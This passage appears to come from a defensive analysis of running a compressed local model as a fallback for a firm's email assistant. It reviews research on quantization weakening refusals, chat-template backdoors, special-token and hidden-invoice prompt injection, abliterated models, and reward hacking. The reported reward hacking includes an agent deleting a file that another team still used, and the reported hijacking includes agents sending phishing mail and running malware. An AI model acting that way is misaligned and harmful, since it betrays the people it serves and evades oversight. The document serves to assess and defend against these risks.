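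Using fewer bits did not always mean fewer safe answers either. At 2 bits, a fourth method, AQLM, kept 89.0% of Llama's answers safe, well above QUIP# at 4 bits. But 2-bit compression can damage the model in ways that the share of safe answers does not measure. With QUIP# at 2 bits, human raters found gibberish or repetition in 6.3% of answers, up from 0.7%, and unsafe answers nearly doubled to 13.5%.

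Kharinaev and colleagues also show how a convenient safety test can miss all of this. SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about what is safe or ethical. The original Llama and an abliterated copy both scored 73.9%, although human raters found only 58.7% of the copy's written answers safe. Choosing the right option requires knowledge about safety, which abliteration leaves largely in place, but it doesn't require the model to refuse anything.

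The firm's 8-billion-parameter fallback does not look especially bad on this evidence. At 4 bits, a model of its type could plausibly lose up to about 9 points, and might lose none. But an operator who has not compared the compressed file with its original has no good grounds for the premise that compression leaves the training's effects intact.

### How refusal can fall while its direction stays the same

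Refusal depends heavily on a direction in the model's activations, and compression hardly changes that direction. Kadadekar computed the refusal direction for 17 original and compressed models and measured the angle between each compressed model's direction and the original one. The cosine stayed above 0.97 (an angle of less than about 14 degrees) in every compressed model, even the Llama 3.2 1B file that lost 68 points of refusal.

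Part of the explanation is that the cosine reflects only the direction of refusal inside the model, not how far a given request pushes the activations in that direction. That distance is the projection a · r̂, which abliteration removes. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses when the projection exceeds 5. If rounding lowers a harmful request's projection from 5.3 to 4.9, the model complies, even though the direction has not changed.

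Kaya measured these projections and found some support for this. When the reply began with a supplied compliant opening, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's projection was 0.80 lower than the original's, and reversing the rounding error raised it slightly. In Llama, which refused more, the projection rose. But in other versions of Qwen, the projection fell nearly as much without the model complying more. When Qwen wrote its own openings, the projection fell by 1.42 without a clear change in behaviour. The projection seems to be one influence among several, and measuring it would be a poor substitute for asking the model harmful questions.

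Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are partly separate processes, which may also matter here. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) argues on the basis of earlier work that a model can keep a clear internal signal of danger and still write the harmful answer. A compressed model could therefore detect the danger but fail to refuse. Nobody could tell from its reply alone whether it had lost the signal too. The difference would matter for repair, because the link between signal and refusal may be easier to restore than the signal itself.

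Kadadekar also found that the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. This fits the idea that compression disturbs safety more than general ability. But the ratio was about the same in files that kept their refusals and files that lost them, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

### Repairing a compressed model

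Researchers have proposed several ways to restore refusals or avoid losing them. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the compressed model to imitate its original. For each prompt, it collects one answer from each model, marks the original's as better, and applies direct preference optimisation to these pairs. To protect the model's general ability, it changes only the weights that matter most for safety, which it finds by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the loss. A large product suggests that removing that weight would change the loss considerably.

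The method reduced the attack success rate against a 4-bit Llama 2 7B from 42.2% to 1.8% by updating 60% of the weights, which took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. Updating only 20% took half an hour and reduced the rate to 13.9%. The starting rate of 42.2% almost exactly matches the one that Chen and colleagues report for QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model as well as compressing it, so some of the damage the method repaired probably came from fine-tuning.

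The paper also compares a 42.4% attack success rate for AWQ with 0.3% for the uncompressed model, but it changed the sampling settings only for AWQ. With the same settings for both, 4-bit AWQ raised the rate by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points, which is still a serious increase.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, using compression to repair the damage that fine-tuning does to refusals. They train a simple classifier at each layer of the original model to separate the activations of harmful and harmless requests. When they compress the fine-tuned model, they choose rounding settings that keep the activations of harmless requests nearly unchanged and move those of harmful requests back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. They tested this on a Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on data with 10% harmful examples. At 8 bits, harmful answers fell from 44.2%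 to 8.7%, and accuracy on general questions fell by about half a point. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card. This could be attractive to a firm that fine-tunes its own fallback, but it does not apply to a model that lost refusals through rounding alone.

Wee and colleagues change the goal of compression itself. Their contrastive alignment loss has the form

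L = L_pull − α × L_push

L_pull measures how far the compressed model's word probabilities are from the chat model's, and L_push measures how far they are from those of the base model, which had no safety training. Minimising L, with α set to 0.75, keeps the compressed model close to the chat model and away from the base model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the procedure took 26 minutes on a data-centre processor, compared with 22 minutes for the method it builds on.

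On Llama 3.1 8B, the safety score was 62.6 before compression, 57.5 with the best rival method and 60.1 with the paper's method, which recovered about half of the loss. But that score is accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test on which an abliterated model did as well as its original. The compressed model may have kept more of its knowledge about safety, but the result is weak evidence that it would refuse an employee who asked for the fake bank email.

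An organisation with a machine-learning engineer could use any of these methods. All three need more than the compressed file. Q-resafe needs the original model or another well-aligned one, Q-realign needs the original from before fine-tuning, and the contrastive loss needs both the chat model and the base model. The three teams worked with formats other than GGUF. Converting a repaired model to GGUF would round its weights again, and the new errors might undo some of the repair.

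For most operators, a less compressed file is a much easier remedy. An 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes about 8.5 gigabytes, less than 4 gigabytes more than the firm's present file. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit copy in that study showed a significant change in refusal rate after Kaya corrected for the number of tests. But Chen and colleagues found that even 8-bit AWQ raised the attack success rate by 3.4 to 15.9 points under the altered sampling settings, so the firm would still have to compare whichever file it chose with the 16-bit original. If the office computer can't hold the original, the firm can rent a machine for the comparison.

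## Chat templates, settings and modified weights

Suppose the firm finds that its 4-bit file and the 16-bit original refuse equally often. That result holds for the text format and settings used in the comparison. The fifth premise is the broader claim that the office computer runs the model the developer tested, in the way the developer tested it. Ferrara (2026) observes in *The model you audit is not the model you ship* that people rarely recheck a model's safety after compressing it. Operators tend to be just as trusting of the server's settings and of any changes a third party made to the file before they downloaded it.

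### The text that a model receives

An application sends a request as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. The model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so the server uses a small program called a chat template to join the messages and mark where each begins.

When the employee asks the email assistant for the fake bank email, the model receives a text that starts with the firm's standing instructions, enclosed in markers that open and close the system's turn. The request, "write an email that impersonates a bank", follows, enclosed in markers for the user's turn. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Different model families use different markers, and a template can add words that nobody typed. Llama 3.2's template adds a date, which Kaya had to hold fixed to make runs comparable.

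Safety post-training makes a refusal more likely given the preceding text, which in training normally includes the chat template's markers. Without them, the request reads like a line from some document, and the model may continue the document, much as a base model would. Its weights are the same, but it is working outside the conditions in which it learned to refuse. Jiang, Xu and colleagues gave the name ChatBug to a related weakness, which arises because the model has to follow a rigid template but its users don't.

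A GGUF file usually contains its own template, so a server can apply the right one without the operator's help, but it may use a different one. In May 2026, a user complained on Hugging Face's forum about the template supplied to Ollama, a popular program for running local models (*Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, 2026). A reply explained that Ollama's templates can differ from those inside GGUF files, and that such problems occasionally occur when a new model family changes a lot. A forum thread is weak evidence of how common the fault is, though the explanation is plausible.

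The person converting a model can also choose the wrong template. The script in *Quantization and Deployment for Finetuned Models*, documentation from the network-security project Stratosphere Linux IPS, checks the model's settings for known markers. If it finds them, it selects the Qwen or Llama 3 format. Otherwise it uses a default, which may not suit a model from another family. An application can also bypass the template by calling a server's plain text-completion interface, which passes on the text unchanged.

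The application can't detect any of this, because it sends the same list of messages whatever the server does with them. Users often notice a badly wrong template, because the model may ramble or write the user's next message, but a slightly wrong one may still produce good summaries.

### How much the template matters

The clearest measurements come from models whose refusals were restored after an attacker had fine-tuned them to comply. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested several ways of doing this. With one repair method on Llama 2, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time when the defender used the same template as the attacker, and 46.3% when the defender used raw text. With a second method, the rate ranged from 2.3% to 66.9%, depending on how well the templates matched. The paper's own method kept the rate between 2.1% and 2.4% as long as the defender used the model's own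 template, but it also did worse with raw text.

Nobody has attacked and repaired the firm's Llama in this way, so a missing template would not necessarily raise the success rate on it to 46.3%. But the results show that refusals can depend so heavily on format that a good score in one format is weak evidence about another.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a more stable pattern. It compared chat models from three families with versions further trained by distillation, and tested each with and without the chat format. The versions distilled with a chat template complied with more harmful requests than the originals in both formats, but the size of the difference varied. So a test in the wrong format might still identify the safer of two models while giving the wrong compliance rate for both.

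Compression may make the format less protective. In *Quantization breaks the format* (2026), which Kaya cites, Park, Kim and Lee tested GGUF models by writing compliant openings into the assistant's turn. At 2 bits, the failures occurred mainly in the smallest models. This is mildly reassuring for a firm with an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, provided its server applies the template correctly.

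### Instructions written for another model

The firm probably wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions that open every request, while watching how the hosted model responded. "Be careful with requests about passwords" might be enough for a large model but too vague for a small one. A prompt can also correct faults that only the hosted model has. If that model refused too many harmless questions about fraud, the firm might have added "do not refuse routine security questions". That instruction could make a more compliant fallback even more likely to write the fake bank email.

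Models also differ in how they receive these instructions. Google's Gemma 3 has no system turn, so its template puts the operator's text at the start of the user's first message, with no marker separating the firm's rules from the employee's requests. An operator who switches to such a model should write and test a separate prompt for it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) suggest that operators could also put safety rules in the template itself, where users would find them harder to get around than rules in a system prompt.

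### What drops out of a shorter context

A local server often accepts less text than the hosted service, partly because a longer context window needs more memory. Suppose the firm's instructions take up 500 tokens, the conversation so far 9,000 and a new email 2,000, while the local server accepts 8,192. The software must drop more than 3,300 tokens. If it drops the oldest text first, it starts with the firm's instructions, including any rule against asking for passwords, and the model answers without them.

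When a conversation exceeds the model's context window, some programs keep the system prompt and drop early messages, and others return an error. An operator needs to know which the fallback does, because a user can cause this by pasting in a long document. Returning an error is safer than dropping the rules without warning, even though it means the fallback doesn't answer that request.

Operators short of memory may also compress the server's cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already read. As a result, two servers can load the same model file and refuse different requests. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured the effect on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. With one 8-bit cache format in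 vLLM, a widely used server program, 30.3% of Qwen 2.5 7B's refusals flipped, roughly 150 times the rate with simulated plain 8-bit rounding.

### Temperature and repeated attempts

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum is over all tokens, and T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at 0 the server always picks the top one. Hosted services and local servers may have different default temperatures, so switching between them can change T without anyone choosing to.

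Suppose the model scores a token that opens a refusal 2 points above a token that opens a compliant answer, and ignore all other tokens. The chance of sampling the compliant opening is 12% at a temperature of 1, about 5% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.3. An employee who asked ten times at 0.7 would have about a 43% chance of getting at least one compliant opening.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested whether four open-weight models' answers vary like this on 876 plain harmful requests. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, resembles the firm's fallback. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the server's random choices) at each of four temperatures. A model judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

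Some of those changes came from comparing different temperatures. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

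The seed should make no difference at a temperature of 0. Larsen attributes the changes that still occurred to the judge and to tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen2.5 came from the judge alone.

Most of these changes, which include shifts from refusal to partial compliance, are also less alarming than a model refusing to help with a bomb and then explaining how to build one. The 112 requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The averages therefore probably overstate how much a model's answers would vary for the fake bank email. They may understate it for a disguised version of the request, because Larsen used no jailbreaks and found that requests of several sentences tended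 to be less stable.

Even so, a single test does not reliably show whether a model will refuse a given request. A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0, but only 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. An operator who tests the fallback at 0 and runs it at 1 would miss much of this variation.

A higher temperature doesn't reliably make a model more compliant on average. In Larsen's tests, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to be useful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. A temperature of 0.7 always increased average harmfulness in models based on Llama, but had no discernible effect in those based on Mistral. But an employee willing to keep trying needs only one compliant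 answer, so the variation between answers matters more than the average.

A low temperature is therefore a sensible default for an email assistant, which rarely needs varied prose. But it won't help when the model is already more likely to comply with a harmful request than to refuse it, because the server will then choose the compliant answer every time.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A firm might fine-tune its fallback model on old emails so that replies match the house style. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. This was surprising because developers had mostly worried about customers who deliberately trained on harmful examples.

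Newer results suggest that the risk from harmless data is real but variable. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then tested it with harmful requests. With clean data, only 3.1% of its answers were harmful. The share rose to 40.4% when 5% of the training examples were harmful and to 51.0% at 20%, so most of the increase had occurred by 5%. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 48.4% after clean training and 48.0% with 5% harmful examples, so a test of ability would not have distinguished the two models.

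The result for clean data may not apply to the firm's emails. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* compared training on Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions, with training on a version that the model had generated itself. The self-generated data improved safety after one pass, and further training left the model only slightly less safe than before. The original Dolly data reduced safety much more. The paper concludes that the newness of the content matters more than the mechanics of training. If so, training on the firm's emails could weaken the model's refusals even if the emails are harmless, because their content is new to the model.

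A firm that fine-tunes its fallback therefore can't rely on the developer's safety results and has to test the new model. It should also check the training data for harmful examples. An archive of office mail, for example, probably contains real phishing messages, and the model would learn to write them if the firm used them as examples of good replies.

### Merged models

Public libraries also contain merged models, which people make by combining the weights of two or more existing models. The usual aim is to combine their skills without more training. In the simplest method, each new weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the original models.

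Suppose both parents started from the same base weights W₀. One received safety training, which added a change s, and training for some skill, which added a. The other learned only a different skill, which added b. Their average is

W = ½(W₀ + s + a) + ½(W₀ + b) = W₀ + ½s + ½a + ½b

The merged model has only half of the safety change. It might still refuse almost everything that the first parent refused, or almost nothing, because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as a relatively small, targeted adjustment to a model's weights, so halving it could plausibly matter. Zong and colleagues restored many refusals by copying one kind of parameter between models, which suggests that the merged model's behaviour would also depend heavily on which parts came from which parent.

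Even if both parent models passed a safety test, the merged model might not, and neither developer has tested its weights. An operator should therefore treat it as a new model with no safety record.

### Models altered to remove refusals

Fine-tuning and merging can damage refusals by accident, while abliteration removes them deliberately. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, found that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. CBS News reported a search that returned more than 8,000, perhaps because the number had grown or the models were counted differently. Removing a model's guardrails once took a specialist, but new tools let non-specialists do it on cheap laptops.

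Like security teams, police may have legitimate uses for these models, such as simulating a terrorist attack. However, altered models may differ from the originals in more than their refusals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some respond to dangerous plans with cheerful encouragement. An operator who wanted only fewer refusals might not want this encouragement.

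An operator is unlikely to install an abliterated model by chance. According to Fogel and colleagues, about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face contained GGUF files in April 2026, so 6,000 altered models are a small part of the library. Many also have names that mention the alteration, because some users look for it. But a count based on such names would miss altered copies with ordinary names, which are the kind that could mislead an operator.

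People are using altered models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied publicly accessible Ollama servers for 293 days. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax in January 2026, they found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed a model's guardrails. They could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed, though the share of harmful prompts could be higher or lower among those they couldn't read.

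The survey covered only exposed servers, so it can't show how common altered models are among private fallbacks. Exposure is the more practical concern for the firm. If its local server accepts connections from the internet, strangers could use the model to write spam or phishing emails without access to the email assistant, and some might also read the firm's instructions. Good refusal training would stop only some of their requests.

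### What an operator can verify

An operator can check most of the fifth premise before sending the model a single harmful request:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Whether the file comes from the developer or somebody else | Whether that publisher is careful or honest |
| Exact file | Which version and quantization level the server has loaded | Whether the developer tested that version |
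| Checksum | Whether the file is identical to the one published | Whether the published file was sound |
| Template | Whether the server formats messages as the developer intended | Whether the model refuses when it does |
| Base or chat version | Whether the developer meant the model to answer users | How much safety training it received |

A checksum is a short code calculated from every byte of a file, so changing a single weight will almost certainly change the code. But the check works only if there is a trustworthy code to compare with, and often there isn't. Developers typically publish full-precision weights, as Fogel and colleagues point out, and leave it to volunteers to make the quantized GGUF files that most people run. A matching checksum then shows only that the operator has the volunteer's file. A high download count doesn't show that anyone has inspected the file, though people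 treat it as a sign of safety.

An operator can avoid relying on a third party's conversion by downloading the developer's own weights, checking them and making the GGUF file in-house. This takes more disk space and some skill, but it leaves the operator with the original weights, which are needed anyway to test whether compression has changed the model's refusals.

The best way to check the template is to log the exact text the server gives the model and compare it with the output of the developer's template for the same messages. This would catch a wrong template in the file as well as one the server had substituted. Inspecting the file alone would miss the substitution. A file with a template isn't necessarily a chat model, because some base models also include one.

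Fogel and colleagues altered chat templates to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger phrase. They did not change the developers' released weights. Across 18 models, the trigger reduced factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change on other requests. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag the files.

The alteration took fewer than ten lines, and a template can run to hundreds, so a reader could easily miss it. An automated comparison with the developer's template would find it immediately. Any difference needs an explanation, but it may not be malicious, since volunteers also correct mistakes in templates. Hugging Face's GGUF files contained 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, and Fogel and colleagues found no independent system for checking them.

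A backdoor in the weights is much harder to find, because nobody can read its purpose from billions of numbers. Quantization can even activate one. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 on models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. If the publisher is the attacker, such a model could have a matching checksum and the correct template, and its full-precision version could pass a safety test. Testing the quantized file would catch a general loss of refusals, but even a thousand harmful requests would miss a triggered backdoor unless one of them contained the trigger.

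## Hidden instructions, tools and the permissions a fallback takes over

Suppose the firm has compared its compressed file with the original, checked the template and found that the fallback nearly always refuses to write the fake bank email. The sixth premise is that a model that refuses harmful requests will also resist hidden instructions, so if it holds, the firm could stop testing there. This premise probably matters more to the firm than any other, since any stranger can send its assistant text by email.

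### The same request from two senders

If the firm's owner asks the assistant to forward last month's correspondence to an outside address, perhaps because a new accountant needs it, the assistant should do so, but it should ignore the same words hidden in white text on a supplier's invoice. Training on which requests are harmful can't teach a model to tell these cases apart, because the request is identical in both.

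| Request | Typed by the employee or owner | Hidden in an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Write an email that impersonates a bank | Refuse | Ignore |
| Forward last month's correspondence | Usually do it | Ignore |

Refusal training deals with the first row. It would help if a supplier hid a request for something openly malicious, but a sensible attacker will ask for something that looks routine. To handle the second row, a model has to track where each piece of text came from and whether its author is entitled to give it instructions.

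Ignoring every instruction in an email would not work either. If an employee writes "deal with whatever the supplier is asking for" and the supplier wants a copy of an order, the assistant should find the order and send it. The employee has authorized some requests from the supplier, but surely not a request for a month of correspondence.

### Training a model on whose instructions count

Developers try to teach this by ranking the sources of instructions. In the ranking that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, the operator's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then text from web pages, files and other tools. The training data includes examples where a lower-ranking instruction conflicts with a higher-ranking one, and the model learns to answer as though it had never read the lower-ranking one. For the invoice, a developer could record the model's summary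 of a clean copy, add the hidden line, and train the model to give the same summary.

In that example, the model should ignore the hidden instruction and still tell the employee what the supplier is charging, so a test that rewards refusals would not measure this skill. Wallace and colleagues found that their training also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which the training had not covered, so the two skills overlap. But the sixth premise depends on the benefit carrying over in the other direction, from refusing harmful requests to ignoring hidden instructions.

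Instructions in outside text seem to remain harder to resist than direct ones, even for a leading developer's model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its hosted model GPT-6 Sol, which withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones. It therefore failed about once in 10,000 direct attempts and once in 35 indirect ones, although the two tests may not have been equally difficult.

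The ranking also works only if the model can distinguish text from different sources. An application that pastes the invoice into the employee's message gives the white text the employee's rank. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes a partial remedy: the program puts boundary markers around outside text and labels it as external.

Some local servers have a further weakness in how they handle the special tokens that open each turn in a chat template. Anybody can type the written form of these tokens, and these servers convert it into the real token even when it appears inside an email. A supplier could then write an invoice that ends the employee's turn partway through and begins what looks to the model like a new message from the operator. Even a model perfectly trained to follow the order of authority would obey that message, because it would appear to come from the operator.

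OpenClaw lists vLLM and LM Studio among the servers where this sometimes happens, and it removes the common markers from outside text before the model reads it. OpenAI and Anthropic already clean up requests to their hosted models, according to OpenClaw. A firm that built its own assistant around a hosted model may therefore never have needed to remove the markers itself, and might not notice that it has to for the fallback.

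### Success within 15 attacks

Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, tests models against hidden instructions and reports the chance that an attacker hijacks the model within 15 attacks. The items for this test are private so that they stay out of training data. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, lists 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The last two are open-weight models, and IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese report on the launch, says such models did much worse than closed ones on this test.

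It is easy to misread these numbers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that Nemotron "was attacked successfully in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which would mean that nearly every attack worked. A much lower success rate per attack can produce the same figure. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds is

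P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)

For Nemotron, P is 0.943 and k is 15, so p is 1 − 0.057^(1/15), or about 17%. The last column of the table shows how many attacks an attacker would need at that success rate to have at least an even chance of succeeding once.

| Model | Hijacked within 15 attacks | Implied rate per attack | Attacks for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
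| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% | about 450 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% | 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% | 4 |

A supplier can easily send four invoices during an outage, but 450 would probably attract attention. The 15-attack figures also understate the difference between the models, because a percentage close to 100 cannot rise much further. Nemotron's figure is 41 times Argon's, but its implied rate per attack is more than 100 times as high.

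The implied rates are rough because the attacks are probably not independent, as some scenarios are easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, every attack on Nemotron would succeed in 94.3% of scenarios and none would succeed in the rest. The 15-attack figure would be unchanged, but the rate per attack would be 94.3% instead of 17%, as Faisal's wording implies. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attacks are stronger than the first, and the implied rate is too high for the first attack.

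Figures for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, possibly an earlier version of this one, allow a rough check of whether repeated attempts succeed independently. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. If attempts were independent, the rate for 15 would be about 3.0%, or 2.2% if the 0.2% was rounded up from 0.15%. The observed rate is lower than both, which is consistent with successes clustering in a few weak scenarios.

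A low score does not make a model immune. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, although Carbon scored 2.5% in Gray Swan's test, almost as good as Argon. The company uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

Two closed models did worse than the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the job. The test involves no attacker. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. According to Faisal, the open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The rate was about 51% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and about 63% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

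Google therefore made the worst model on one test and the best on the other. An operator can't infer much about a model's resistance to misuse from its developer or from its being open-weight. A fallback that resists the hidden instructions in every invoice could still archive unanswered mail when asked to clear an inbox.

### Whether refusal predicts resistance

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest counterexample to the sixth premise. It was one of two hosted models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts. But in the comparison The Space Lab reports, attackers hijacked it within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, ten times the figure for Claude Opus 5. Part of its resistance to jailbreaks may come from filters for subjects such as chemical weapons, which would not catch a request to forward mail.

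GPT-OSS-20B, which can run on a good office computer, is another example. It ranked first for refusing harmful requests in the study by Li and colleagues. But in its model card for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI acknowledges that they generally did worse than its hosted o4-mini at following higher-ranking instructions when lower-ranking ones conflicted. An operator who chose this model for its refusals would still know little about whether it would follow instructions hidden in the invoice.

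Models that resist jailbreaks poorly also seem to resist prompt injection poorly. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. It tested jailbreaks and agent hijacking, CAISI's term for prompt injection against a model with tools. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

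The simulation matters because a hijacking test has to give the model something to do. In earlier work, CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The agent has tools in each environment and works on a legitimate task, but the material it reads along the way contains the attacker's instruction. The office workspace is close to the firm's situation. The outcome is an action, such as a sent email, so nobody has to judge whether a reply sounds like a refusal.

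An operator cannot use the 12-fold ratio without an absolute rate. DeepSeek's models would have obeyed about 12% of hidden instructions if the US models obeyed 1%, but about 60% if the US models obeyed 5%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using their vendors' services. That is plausible for DeepSeek and gpt-oss but presumably not for GPT-5 or Claude, whose developers do not release the weights. If those closed models were tested through their vendors' services, the comparison usefully resembles a switch from a hosted model to a local fallback, and some of the gap may come from the services.

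Kimi may fit the same pattern. CAISI and UK AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and the related K3.1 Pro did badly in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions. A developer that does little to train its models to refuse misuse may well also do little to train them to resist hidden instructions.

Failing a refusal test is therefore a fairly good sign that a model will also obey hidden instructions, but the sixth premise relies on the model passing, which is much weaker evidence that it won't obey them.

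### From large open-weight models to a small local one

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL compete with the leading hosted models and are not the sort of model a small firm compresses to fit an office computer. OpenClaw warns that smaller models are more susceptible to hijacking and tells operators not to use them for agents with tools or for "untrusted inboxes", which is how the firm uses its fallback. It considers a smaller model usually fine for a chat assistant with trusted input and no tools.

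OpenClaw's page about local models recommends the largest full-size version the operator can run, because small or heavily quantized models raise the risk of prompt injection. For comfortable use as an agent, it suggests at least two fully equipped Mac Studios or similar hardware, which costs about $30,000 or more. The same page has the sample configuration that makes a local model the first fallback for Claude Sonnet. An operator who copies the sample and loads an 8-billion-parameter model gets a working fallback that goes against the page's own advice.

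The evidence OpenClaw cites comes from a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised with AI companies and British and US government institutes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and that every model failed at least once. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rates for the action alone were presumably higher.

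Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. These figures fit OpenClaw's conclusion that resistance rises with capability within a family of models, but all three are hosted models from one developer. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, so the difference between developers was larger than the difference between sizes of Claude.

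Some evidence even favours small models. Debenedetti and colleagues, who created AgentDojo, found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. A weak model may obey the hidden instruction but be unable to find the correspondence or call the mail tool correctly, so the attack fails. The firm can't count on this, because it has presumably chosen a fallback that can search files and send mail. A fallback that better meets the first premise is less likely to make the mistakes that would stop an attack.

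OpenClaw's warning about heavy quantization is plausible, since rounding can change how a model treats harmful requests. But the studies by Kadadekar and by Kaya measured refusals and compliance with jailbreaks, and neither tested instructions hidden in the material a model was working on. A compressed model could keep its refusals and lose some of its ability to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only process, or the reverse.

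The warning about missing filters has more direct support. The Space Lab describes an Anthropic test of browser use in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without extra safeguards. With them, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The safeguards were probes that look for injected text in what the model reads and a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they happen. If each scenario counts once, a true success rate of up to about 2% could still have produced no successful attacks by chance. The office computer has neither safeguard unless the firm installs its own.

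None of this gives a figure for the firm's fallback. The large open-weight models show that a capable, recent model can do very badly, and an 8-billion-parameter model could do better or worse depending on how its developer trained it. The firm would be guessing unless it tested that model on that kind of task.

### A switch in the middle of a task

An employee asks the assistant to check each of the morning's invoices against the order on file and write to any supplier whose total looks wrong. The hosted model reads six invoices and ignores the white text in the third. Before it can open the seventh, the provider returns a "too many requests" error, and the routing software moves the conversation to the office computer.

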